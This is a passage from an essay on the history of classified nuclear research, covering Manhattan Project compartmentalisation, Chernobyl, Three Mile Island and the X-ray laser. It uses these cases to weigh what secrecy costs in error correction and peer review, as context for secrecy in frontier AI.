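# What the history of classified research says about the costs of secrecy in frontier AI

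## What is classified research, and what could secrecy cost it?

Classified research is scientific or technical work whose results a government restricts by law to people it has cleared. The United States built much of its classification system around nuclear weapons, and nuclear science has the longest record of how secrecy affects a field. Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is now becoming less open too. Companies withhold methods and models, and in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. How did secrecy harm nuclear science, how good is the evidence, and how much of it applies to AI?

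### Voluntary silence and wartime compartments

Before 1940 American scientists faced almost no restrictions on publishing, and nuclear physicists imposed the first important ones on themselves. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might follow. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history and handbook of the US system, describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to hold back their fission results. He did not succeed that year. Communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, was poor, and not all the Americans agreed that silence was necessary. The government did not want to censor the research itself, and in April 1940 an admiral sitting in on its uranium committee suggested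 that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought fit. That June Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, started a procedure for reviewing fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited circle of researchers, and journals would eventually print them under their original date so that authors kept their claim to priority.

In the same month President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Council, a body of mostly civilian experts working on weapons for the armed services. Its members adopted compartmentalisation, dividing projects so that teams could not see one another's work. Quist finds that civilian administrators began the practice to persuade sceptical officers that academics could keep a secret, although scientists later blamed the Army for it. Quist also finds that the council's secretary later thought compartmentalisation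 had probably gone too far.

The Army took over the bomb project, soon known as the Manhattan Project, in June 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on need-to-know, which meant that cleared people saw only what their own tasks required. His staff cut up the blueprints of production plants and split orders for raw materials among many suppliers. Groves wanted to keep scientists focused on their work as well as prevent espionage. He told a hearing in 1954 that if he had brought the leading scientists into the whole project, "they would never do their own job". *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, recounts how Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded Groves to make an exception and allow regular colloquia where the heads of research divisions shared their problems. The wartime project is therefore an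 imperfect test of compartmentalisation, since its best-known laboratory ran partly without it.

### The Tolman Committee and the Atomic Energy Act

Nobody gave much thought to the principles of secrecy until the war was over. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, a physical chemist and one of his advisers, to propose a policy for declassification, the official release of classified information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, first met on 13 November and reported four days later. Its members doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long. They wrote that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on.

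John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped to run the resulting system, explained it in *Physics Today* in November 1950. The committee sorted information into three classes:

- Basic science with little direct bearing on producing or using nuclear materials, for immediate release. Nearly all medical research fell here.
- Information that would help the nation in the long run but also bore directly on production or military use. Its release would depend on how international events developed.
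- Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures and key technological achievements, which would stay closed until the threat of atomic war had really receded.

Reviewers were to ask whether outsiders already knew a fact or could work it out with theory and minor experiments, and to weigh that against the harm of disclosing it. President Truman approved the policy and the first declassification guide followed in March 1946.

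Congress eventually took a stricter approach. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, would have restricted only technical information related to basic science, leaving the science itself free. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, put nearly the whole subject into a new legal category, Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use for power.

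In the United States, information ordinarily becomes secret only when an authorised official decides it should, but Restricted Data is born secret. Information that fits the definition is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A private researcher can thus create knowledge that they may not pass on and, without a clearance, may not even be allowed to keep. Such cases have been rare. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that privately developed information on separating isotopes by laser was Restricted Data.

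The doctrine is a little less absolute in practice than its name suggests. Officials still have to judge whether a given item fits the definition, and Quist points to an exception for new methods of isotope separation, which stay open until they show practical promise and so, in his term, are classified at "adolescence". Congress also loosened the test for release in 1954, when it wanted industry to build reactors. The old law had allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect defence and security, which is very hard to show for any technical fact. The new law allowed publication if it posed no "undue risk".

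### Levels, access and release

Classified information has one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its disclosure could do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but they can see only the items they need for their work, a rule called need-to-know. Special access limits a programme to a list of approved people, even among those with the right clearance. Two physicists in the same building with identical clearances may therefore be unable to discuss their results with each other.

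The procedure that the Army adopted in 1946 for releasing documents was slow by design. A laboratory director examined each document, a specialist reviewer checked it against the guide, and a central office made the final decision. About 500 documents had been released by the end of that year. In September 1948 the Commission began to recognise whole areas of research as unclassified, which let laboratories publish some work without central review. Manley reports that sixty per cent of the 1,250 papers released in 1949 bypassed the central authority. General articles for the public were harder to release. Manley traced an imaginary one through a dozen offices, several committees and conceivably the President, and suggested that it might never get through.

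Secrets outside the nuclear category usually have a set date for declassification. The Defense Science Board (1970), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, described a schedule under which much Top Secret technical information was downgraded to Secret after three years and to Confidential after three more, then declassified after another six. Restricted Data, the nuclear category, is classified indefinitely, according to a manual in the library of the Federation of American Scientists, so it stays secret until someone reviews it. Nuclear secrets are still handled separately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* noted in September 2026 that executive orders govern almost all classification, with nuclear weapons information the main exception.

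Soviet secrecy differed in kind from American classification, which restricted parts of a society that otherwise published freely. The Soviet state owned nearly the whole economy and censored all publishing. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* cites a count showing that the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees between 1930 and 1941 and published 3,990 of them. Secrecy was as strict within the state as it was toward outsiders. In August 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to tell the Finance Ministry, which was drawing up the national budget, how many camp prisoners and guards the budget had to support. The Soviet record shows how far secrecy can go, but it mixes the effects of secrecy with those of dictatorship and central planning, so it is weaker evidence of what classification does by itself.

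### Four possible costs

The costs at issue here are losses to the side that keeps the secret, or to states collectively. There are four:

- Uncorrected errors. A mistake in a measurement, a design or a safety rule survives because the people who would recognise it never see it.
- Weakened peer review. A classified report reaches a small number of cleared readers, and Quist observes that none of them may have the expertise for an exacting review. Errors get through as a result, but a weak idea may also keep its funding, and standards may sink over the years.
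- Repeated or prevented work. One team spends months on a result that another already holds, or never begins because the missing piece sits in someone else's compartment.
- Harder international agreement. Governments that hide what they have cannot easily agree on limits to it or check each other's promises. The 1946 Act added a legal obstacle, forbidding exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

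Weakened review and uncorrected errors overlap, since poor review can let errors survive. They are worth separating because an error can also persist when reviewers find it but nobody tells the people at risk.

All four are gross costs, because they leave out the benefit of slowing rivals. A programme that loses six months to its own rules may still gain an advantage if classification delays its rival by two years. Quist thinks secrecy generally slows science, but insists on weighing the two delays against each other.

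### How to test a claim about secrecy

Complaints about secrecy are common, and most are hard to check. Szilard made one of the boldest to a Senate committee in December 1945. He said compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for atomic bombs. British scientists, who worked without such barriers, reached this conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that if the Americans had realised it themselves in 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

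Any such claim depends on an account of what would have happened without secrecy. Szilard's is easier to check than most, because the British worked on the same problem at the same time with fewer barriers between researchers. That comparison supports a delay of some months in reaching the conclusion. It does not show that bombs could have been ready before June 1944, which would also have required a government ready to act on the idea in 1940 and an industry able to build the plants that much sooner. American officials needed a lot of persuading that a bomb was feasible at all.

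The effects of secrecy also have to be separated from those of other problems. Wartime projects were hurried, military ones were hierarchical, and in a new science many mistakes came from ignorance that openness would not have cured. For example, secrecy explains at most part of why the Manhattan Project did not adopt the Naval Research Laboratory's method of enriching uranium until 1944. The Navy's scientists complained that their requests for information went unanswered, and need-to-know may explain why nobody below Groves, who ran the project, was in a position to argue. But Groves had known about the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942, so need-to-know cannot explain why he passed over the method.

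Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that reviewers have examined only a small fraction of classified records for release. Failures that led to a hearing, a lawsuit or a memoir are much easier to find than routine work that went well under the same rules, which makes secrecy look worse than it was. But agencies also have reasons to keep embarrassing records classified, and two teams may never notice that they duplicated an experiment, which makes secrecy look better than it was. I would not assume that the two biases cancel out.

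The available figures do not settle the question either. In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison (2017) found that at least a third of the Lithuanian KGB's archived paperwork from 1954 to 1982 existed to keep track of other secret paperwork. This is one of the few hard numbers on the burden of secrecy, but Harrison warns that the archived files may not represent everything the officers wrote or how they spent their time. In the United States, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the last government-wide figures on classification decisions date from 2017, because the agencies' data were too poor to keep publishing. Without a total number of secret projects, nobody can say what share went wrong.

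### The 1970 task force

The closest thing to an official assessment of these costs came from the Pentagon. Late in 1969 the Defense Science Board set up a Task Force on Secrecy at the request of John Foster, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, a leading figure in developing the hydrogen bomb, and the plasma physicist Marshall Rosenbluth. The task force consulted Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and the director of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, among others.

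Foster's office asked whether the security system really kept information from potential enemies, and for how long. It also asked how to define more narrowly what deserved protection, and at which points controls should apply between research and deployment. In its July 1970 report, the task force guessed that vital secrets could not be relied on to last more than a year. It also named costs that match the ones above: classification could stifle critical discussion and review, special access could shut out competent people, and secrecy raised barriers between nations.

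These critics had spent their careers working under secrecy and had no obvious interest in disparaging it. Seitz had warned in 1955, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if the other side learned everything and gave nothing back. But their report does little to measure the costs of secrecy. They left monetary costs aside, looked at only a few cases in detail, and examined a single special access programme. They credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computing, but did not compare these fields with one that had stayed closed.

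## Did secrecy keep safety errors from being corrected?

Secrecy can cause an accident when a rule stops someone who knows about a hazard from telling the people who could remove it. To show that this happened, we need evidence that someone understood the danger beforehand, that the restriction kept the warning from the people in charge, and that those people would probably have acted on it. Few of the well-known nuclear cases meet all three conditions.

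### Uranium storage at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction if too much of it sits in one place, and a smaller amount is enough in water. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby. The Los Alamos physicists understood this. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb would work, and their subordinates knew less.

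Los Alamos discovered the hazard while trying to solve a different problem. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir of his time there as a young physicist, Richard Feynman recalled that the Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring how enriched their uranium was, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, said he would have to go and watch them work. The Army refused because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. It eventually relented, and in about 1944 Segrè visited Oak Ridge and reported that the staff were handling and storing uranium unsafely.

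Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor, according to *Searching for a response* (2019), a historical article on Feynman's wartime work. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, an online biography, quotes his description of what he found. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled in one room but missed a second pile on the other side of the wall. Feynman had orders not to explain the danger to the staff. He replied, as his superiors had advised, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew about the danger. The Army let him tell them, and he explained, among other things, why they should not wheel containers of uranium solution around the site.

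In this case, a need-to-know rule blocked a safety warning, and the staff learned of the danger once the Army relaxed the rule. The discovery also depended on luck, since Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to fix a measurement. But the details come mainly from Feynman, who told the story decades later and liked telling anecdotes. Physicists at Clinton Laboratories, also in Oak Ridge, gave one of the uranium plants early guidance on the same hazard, so Feynman may not have been the only person to warn the staff. No accident happened, and nobody can say how likely one was.

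### The RBMK reactor and Chernobyl

The RBMK was a large Soviet power reactor that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to cool the fuel. It had two dangerous features. First, when more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and produce even more steam. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction, had graphite sections below their absorbing parts. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived, which sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly raise the reactor's power. Both effects were worst when operators had pulled out most of the rods.

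In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg traced who had known about these features before the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the commission's findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), along with a new assessment by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the agency's director.

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with well under the equivalent of 15 rods in the core. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Yet in May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the design, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission concluded from that year's records that specialists already understood that the accident resulted from the design,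 but nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants.

After the accident, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, new regulations required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with fewer than 26 rods in the core, and to shut it down if the number fell below 15. Operators at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limit was there to help them keep power even across a very large core. The operating procedures treated the limit the same way and did not mention that the emergency shutdown might fail below it. The number of rods was also hard to check, because a computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it and the equipment stood about 50 metres from the control desk.

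In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl. The new Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which exploded less than two and a half years later. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous, and the engineers proposed redesigning the rods and limiting the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. In 1984 the chief designer told all RBMK plants that it intended to impose such a limit. It never did, and INSAG found that the matter had apparently been forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

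On 26 April 1986, during a test of a backup power supply, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 let the power fall far below the planned level and raised almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. INSAG thought the rods were probably a decisive factor, although it could not establish for certain what had started the surge. Later studies calculated that with only seven rods' worth of margin, a shutdown would have strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

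Withholding information probably mattered more after the Leningrad accident in 1975 than after the Ignalina finding in 1983. When the Chernobyl operators broke the rod limit, they were running their reactor much as the Leningrad operators had run theirs 11 years earlier. They could have learned from an honest explanation of the Leningrad accident that the limit protected them from a runaway reaction. News of the Ignalina finding reached the plants, though only as notice of a planned restriction. The designers knew about the effect in full and still did not fix it.

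Several other things held back the designers. They had accepted a strong steam effect because it let them get more energy out of each load of fuel. They had not calculated how bad the consequences could be, partly because Soviet computers and software were poor. Until 1984 their safety regulator belonged to the same ministry as they did. INSAG blamed weak regulation, a poor safety culture and a lack of communication between organisations, and did not single out formal secrecy. But engineers had proposed several of the eventual remedies years before the explosion. Less than six weeks after it, Soviet authorities announced safety measures that included keeping more rods in the core. They later redesigned the rods and added a shutdown system that inserted its rods in about 2.5 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the old one.

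### What the Soviet Union told the world

The Soviet Union continued to withhold information after the Chernobyl accident. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government had identified defects in the reactor. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, the Soviet delegation blamed the accident on an improbable series of violations by the operators. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* that the Soviet account did acknowledge the dangerous effect of steam. But the delegation did not mention that the shutdown system could make an accident worse.

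INSAG largely accepted this account in its first report, known as INSAG-1, which the IAEA circulated with *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). INSAG could not check the operating rules, and it repeated Soviet experts' false claim that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat. Nuclear Engineering International notes that Western nuclear spokesmen also readily endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, because they wanted to reassure the public that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen in their own countries.

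Even partial disclosure helped outsiders find the cause missing from the official explanation. The Soviet delegation had supplied data on the positions of the control rods and the distribution of power just before the explosion. Using these data in their models, some analysts abroad found that steam alone could not easily reproduce the surge, so they looked for another cause and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987. This is some of the best evidence for openness in the Chernobyl case, because people with no access to the reactor or its designers corrected the official explanation within about a year.

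INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, followed in November 1992. It withdrew several accusations against the operators and put much more weight on the reactor's design and on Soviet regulation. INSAG still thought the operators had made serious mistakes, above all by changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, who had supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was criticising the operators for running the reactor in conditions that the regulations allowed and that they could not avoid. He had an obvious interest in clearing himself, but INSAG had already conceded part of the argument.

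### Safety of American nuclear weapons

People inside the US classified system knew for years that some nuclear weapons were less safe than they could be. The issue became public in the spring of 1990, after the weapons laboratories recommended keeping one type of short-range missile off bombers on alert and urgently modifying some nuclear artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate, and they published an extract from their findings as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990). Foster was the official who had commissioned the 1970 task force on secrecy.

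The panel's report, which the committee published that December as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), described how long the fixes took. Sandia National Laboratories developed a better electrical safety system in 1972, and the first weapon to include it entered the stockpile in 1977. A presidential task group under Judge William Clark found in 1985 that the government had identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but had not begun to modify older weapons until 1984. In 1988 a second review, under Gordon Moe, warned that attention to safety had waned and that the risk of an accident would stay unacceptably high until the government resolved the outstanding problems. Drell's panel agreed that serious issues had gone unattended for at least a decade after people knew about them.

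Need-to-know rules do not explain this delay, because the people who could have ordered the changes had clearances and knew about the problems. The panel blamed their priorities. The armed services wanted lighter and more powerful weapons, and the budget favoured building new weapons over improving old ones that the services expected to replace. Most members of the safety review groups were officers and civilians who reported to the service buying the weapon. The Energy Department's senior post for weapon safety had no permanent holder for more than three years.

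Secrecy may have had a less direct effect, because voters could not press the government to fix a problem they had never heard of. The government took the missiles off alert bombers the same year the issue became public. But the laboratories had already warned about it, and the Cold War was ending, which made it easier to give up some military performance for safety. The classified system could also act quickly. The panel called the modification of the artillery shells exemplary, and noted that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion and none had scattered plutonium since 1968.

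Drell and his colleagues wanted independent teams of cleared specialists to challenge each weapon's design, with the right to take disagreements to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. They did not recommend declassification as the solution. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, judged that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, partly by retiring older weapons. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to overstate the government's progress.

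### Fallout and public trust

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was equivalent to about 15 megatons of TNT, instead of the predicted 6 or so, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The error seems to have come more from ignorance than from secrecy. The scientists had misjudged the physics, and there is no sign that anyone else had the right answer but could not pass it on. If the work had been open, more physicists might have checked the prediction and caught the error, but they might also have made the same wrong assumption.

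Officials' public statements about fallout are a better example of secrecy. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout in the 1950s and 1960s "probably contributed significantly" to the Atomic Energy Commission's loss of credibility. He knew the classification system well and his judgement is cautious, but he gives no polls or other measurements, and many other things affected public opinion of the Commission.

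Distrust also affected the Department of Energy, which later took over the weapons programme. In the department's *Responsible Openness* (1997), an advisory panel led by the lawyer Richard Meserve wrote that decades of secrecy had created enormous suspicion. The department had recently begun to reveal radioactive releases from its plants and radiation experiments on people. The panel worried that the department would struggle to find sites for nuclear waste or to transport radioactive material through towns, because residents would suspect it of hiding the risks.

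Classification was only part of the reason for the distrust. The panel found that most of the department's documents were not classified, but poor filing made many of them impossible to find, which led the public to suspect that officials were hiding something sinister. Officials were also losing track of what their own department had done. Neither Quist nor the panel points to a particular safety error that lasted longer because fallout data were secret, so this case is much better evidence of lost trust than of uncorrected mistakes.

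### Three Mile Island, where nothing was classified

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling, which they should have left on. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and that someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

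On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was running near full power, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated why the earlier incident had not prepared them. Its chairman was the mathematician John Kemeny, who had worked in one of Feynman's groups at Los Alamos.

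Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, and the federal regulator had each investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in the same situation. The President's Commission found that a senior engineer at the company had called for clearer instructions 13 months before the accident, but that the warning "fell between the cracks". In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, raised a similar concern. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and did not alert its customers. It had also not told them that valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at its plants.

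The operators of Three Mile Island might have missed a warning even if the company had sent one. Analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and could take months to pass them on. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. Even so, the President's Commission concluded that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding its own engineer.

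This case closely resembles the years before Chernobyl, when designers also knew about a danger and failed to explain it to operators. Because this case happened in an industry without classification, the breakdown in communication at Chernobyl is not by itself evidence that secrecy caused the disaster. Large organisations lose warnings for ordinary reasons, such as overwork, fear of alarming customers or confusion over whose job it is to act.

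The two countries differed more after their first serious accidents. Kemeny's commission published its findings, including the ignored memo, seven months after Three Mile Island, and American utilities and regulators made far-reaching changes. Soviet operators had still not learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident more than ten years later. This contrast supports the claim that secrecy slowed the correction of errors, but classification cannot account for the whole difference, because the United States also had an independent inquiry and a free press.

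Oak Ridge is the clearest case of secrecy blocking a safety warning, though its documentation is thin. The Leningrad accident is a strong case of officials withholding a cause from people who needed it, but the role of formal secrecy is less clear. The Ignalina finding and the American weapons do not show secrecy preventing a correction, because people with the power to act already knew about the danger. At Oak Ridge and after Leningrad, staff lacked an explanation of why a routine practice could kill people, which they could have been given without learning how to build a bomb.

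## Could peer review work inside classified programmes?

People can only warn about problems they have noticed. Secrecy makes them less likely to notice problems because fewer people examine the work, and those who do often come from the same laboratories, use the same computer models and depend on the same budget.

### Why a small, similar group misses more

A simple formula separates the effect of numbers from the effect of similarity. Suppose that each reviewer has probability p of catching a particular flaw, independently of the others. Suppose also that with probability c the flaw falls into a blind spot that the whole group shares, in which case nobody catches it. The probability that n reviewers all miss the flaw is then

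$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^n$$

The first term is the chance of a shared blind spot. The second is the chance that the group has no shared blind spot but every member still misses the flaw. The table below uses p = 0.05. All the numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves, and nobody has measured them in a weapons laboratory.

| Reviewers | Shared blind spot (c) | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
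| 10 insiders | 0.30 | 72% |
| 10 varied outsiders | 0.05 | 62% |
| 200 insiders | 0.30 | 30% |
| 200 varied outsiders | 0.05 | 5% |

Adding reviewers greatly reduces the risk at first, but can never bring it below c. Replacing insiders with a more varied group makes only a modest difference in a panel of ten, but removes most of the remaining risk in a panel of 200.

The value of p also depends on what reviewers can see. If ten insiders had the full data and each had a 20 per cent chance of catching the flaw, they would all miss it about 38 per cent of the time even if c were 0.3. A thousand outsiders who cannot see the relevant data would miss it every time, because their p is zero. A few cleared experts may therefore be worth more than a large audience that sees only a summary.

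Quist describes another way secrecy can lower p. Scientists learn much about each other's work from conversation, and in open fields some of them keep in touch with other laboratories and pass the news to colleagues. In classified fields, Quist writes, information travels mostly in written reports, and nobody seems to play this role. A report may leave out doubts about an instrument that its builder would admit in conversation.

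### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Its leading advocates were Edward Teller, who had served on the 1970 task force on secrecy, and his colleague Lowell Wood. They hoped it would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The idea gained political importance after March 1983, when President Reagan called for the missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars.

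The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, later examined what the two men had told officials. According to its *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Teller wrote to the President's science adviser, George Keyworth, on 22 December 1983, six days after an apparently successful underground test. He said the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about a more powerful version, which had not yet undergone a nuclear test. He said a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force.

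Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design programme, thought Teller was misleading both men. He drafted a letter to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open, and another to tell Nitze that such a device was "not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them, and he did not. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller was an optimist and would not be misled. He also did not want Woodruff to discuss funding with Nitze. Woodruff put his case to both officials in person but left Nitze nothing in writing. He never reached Robert McFarlane, the National Security Advisor, who had received a similar letter from Teller. In February 1986 Batzel himself told a House committee that no data yet supported the claim about the desk-sized device.

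Meanwhile other physicists had found that the instrument used to record the laser's brightness also responded to the nuclear explosion, so some of the apparent laser light was spurious. George Maenchen of Livermore raised the problem in a memo soon after the December 1983 test. In August 1984 Los Alamos, a rival weapons laboratory, measured a laser by a different method and saw little or no sign that it was working. Livermore reported a spectacular result in March 1985, and Los Alamos physicists then confirmed the instrument fault in a test of their own.

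The correction came too late for some people who had heard the claims. In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, using results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey to give his own view. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), an earlier audit, found that Livermore had presented its results to the missile defence office in June 1985 and returned with revised data in July, about a year and a half after Maenchen's memo.

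The press made the dispute public in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* reported that 30 members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to fix the instruments before it spent $30 million on the next experiment. The Pentagon went ahead, and in its 1986 audit GAO agreed that there had been no need to wait. GAO accepted that the power readings had been inaccurate but denied that the instrument had a "design flaw". It said it could not explain why in an unclassified document, so readers could not check its judgement.

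The test took place on 28 December 1985. Hecht writes in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that it showed the beam was less bright than scientists had thought, and that efforts to focus the beam also failed. Underground tests of X-ray lasers continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but never produced a weapon.

Woodruff had resigned his post in October 1985. His complaint to the University of California, which ran the laboratory, became public two years later. He told reporters they would never learn which statements he was disputing, because the information was "legitimately classified" (*Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

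The 1988 audit complicates the story of a lone honest scientist, because GAO found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's, resembled most of the ones he objected to. In a January 1984 memorandum, Woodruff had written that two of the three measurements Teller cited were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". The Livermore scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about who was right. But the auditors used the laboratory's official statements as their standard without checking whether those statements were correct. They showed that optimism was common at Livermore, but not that it was justified. A congressman later called the audit biased and demanded a retraction. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

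The Department of Energy had also ordered George Dacey, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to conduct an inquiry. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. Dacey conceded that the record would have been more complete if more of Woodruff's views had been in writing.

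Defenders of classified review can fairly say it worked here. Cleared scientists noticed the fault early, and a rival laboratory confirmed it. GAO found that every critic named in the press had either taken part in the programme or peer-reviewed it. Outsiders could not have found the fault because they did not have the data.

The failure came afterwards, much as it did with the safety warnings that never reached reactor operators. The head of an unclassified laboratory could have made the same decision about the letters as Batzel did. But in an open field, Woodruff could have published his objections, and Nitze or Casey could have asked any physicist for a second opinion. Energy Secretary John Herrington responded to the affair by discouraging public disagreement, according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

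Secrecy also affected good and bad news unequally. Hecht recounts that in February 1981 an aviation magazine published leaked figures for the beam's power, along with a plan for using the laser against missiles. Outside physicists doubted the plan but had no measurements to check the figures against.

Livermore also built an unclassified X-ray laser, powered by a large optical laser instead of a bomb. It first worked in July 1984. Dennis Matthews, who led the experiments, described it at a public meeting that October, alongside a Princeton physicist who had obtained a similar result with a much smaller machine. Other groups later built smaller and better versions. An earlier claim of an X-ray laser, from the University of Utah in 1972, had faded quickly when other laboratories could not reproduce it.

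These comparisons favour openness, but they also reflect the cost of the experiments. An optical laser could fire several shots a day, whereas the bomb-driven laser needed a nuclear test each time. Very few laboratories could have repeated that experiment, even with full access to the results. Hecht thinks there is a reasonable case that the bomb-driven device was the first X-ray laser, but doubts that the evidence will ever be published. In Discover's *X-ray Dreams*, the programme's last manager would say only that the later tests had produced a robust beam.

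### Fusion in secret and in the open

Fusion research allows a broader comparison. Physicists have tried for decades to get useful energy by joining light atomic nuclei, pursuing one method largely in secret and another mostly in public.

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers or other beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until it burns. *Laser Fusion*, Kidder's first-hand history, dates Livermore's programme to 1962. The physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, so the government classified much of the research.

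In the 1980s Livermore and Los Alamos ran a programme called Halite-Centurion, which used underground nuclear tests to study whether fuel capsules would ignite if they received enough energy. The New York Times revealed a dispute over the programme in March 1988. The government allowed its scientists to say that the tests had settled basic doubts about feasibility, but kept the data secret. A bomb supplies far more energy than any laser, however, so the practical question was how large a laser would have to be. Critics without access to the results had little basis for accepting or rejecting the official view.

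One critic was Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist whom Los Alamos had dismissed in 1987. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported his view that the laboratory was basing its plans on lasers nearly ten times too weak, and that a sustained reaction would need at least 100 megajoules. The National Academy of Sciences, which had reviewed the field in 1986, agreed to review it again. Its second panel had access to classified results, and in 1990 it recommended that the government build a laser of one to two megajoules and try to achieve ignition.

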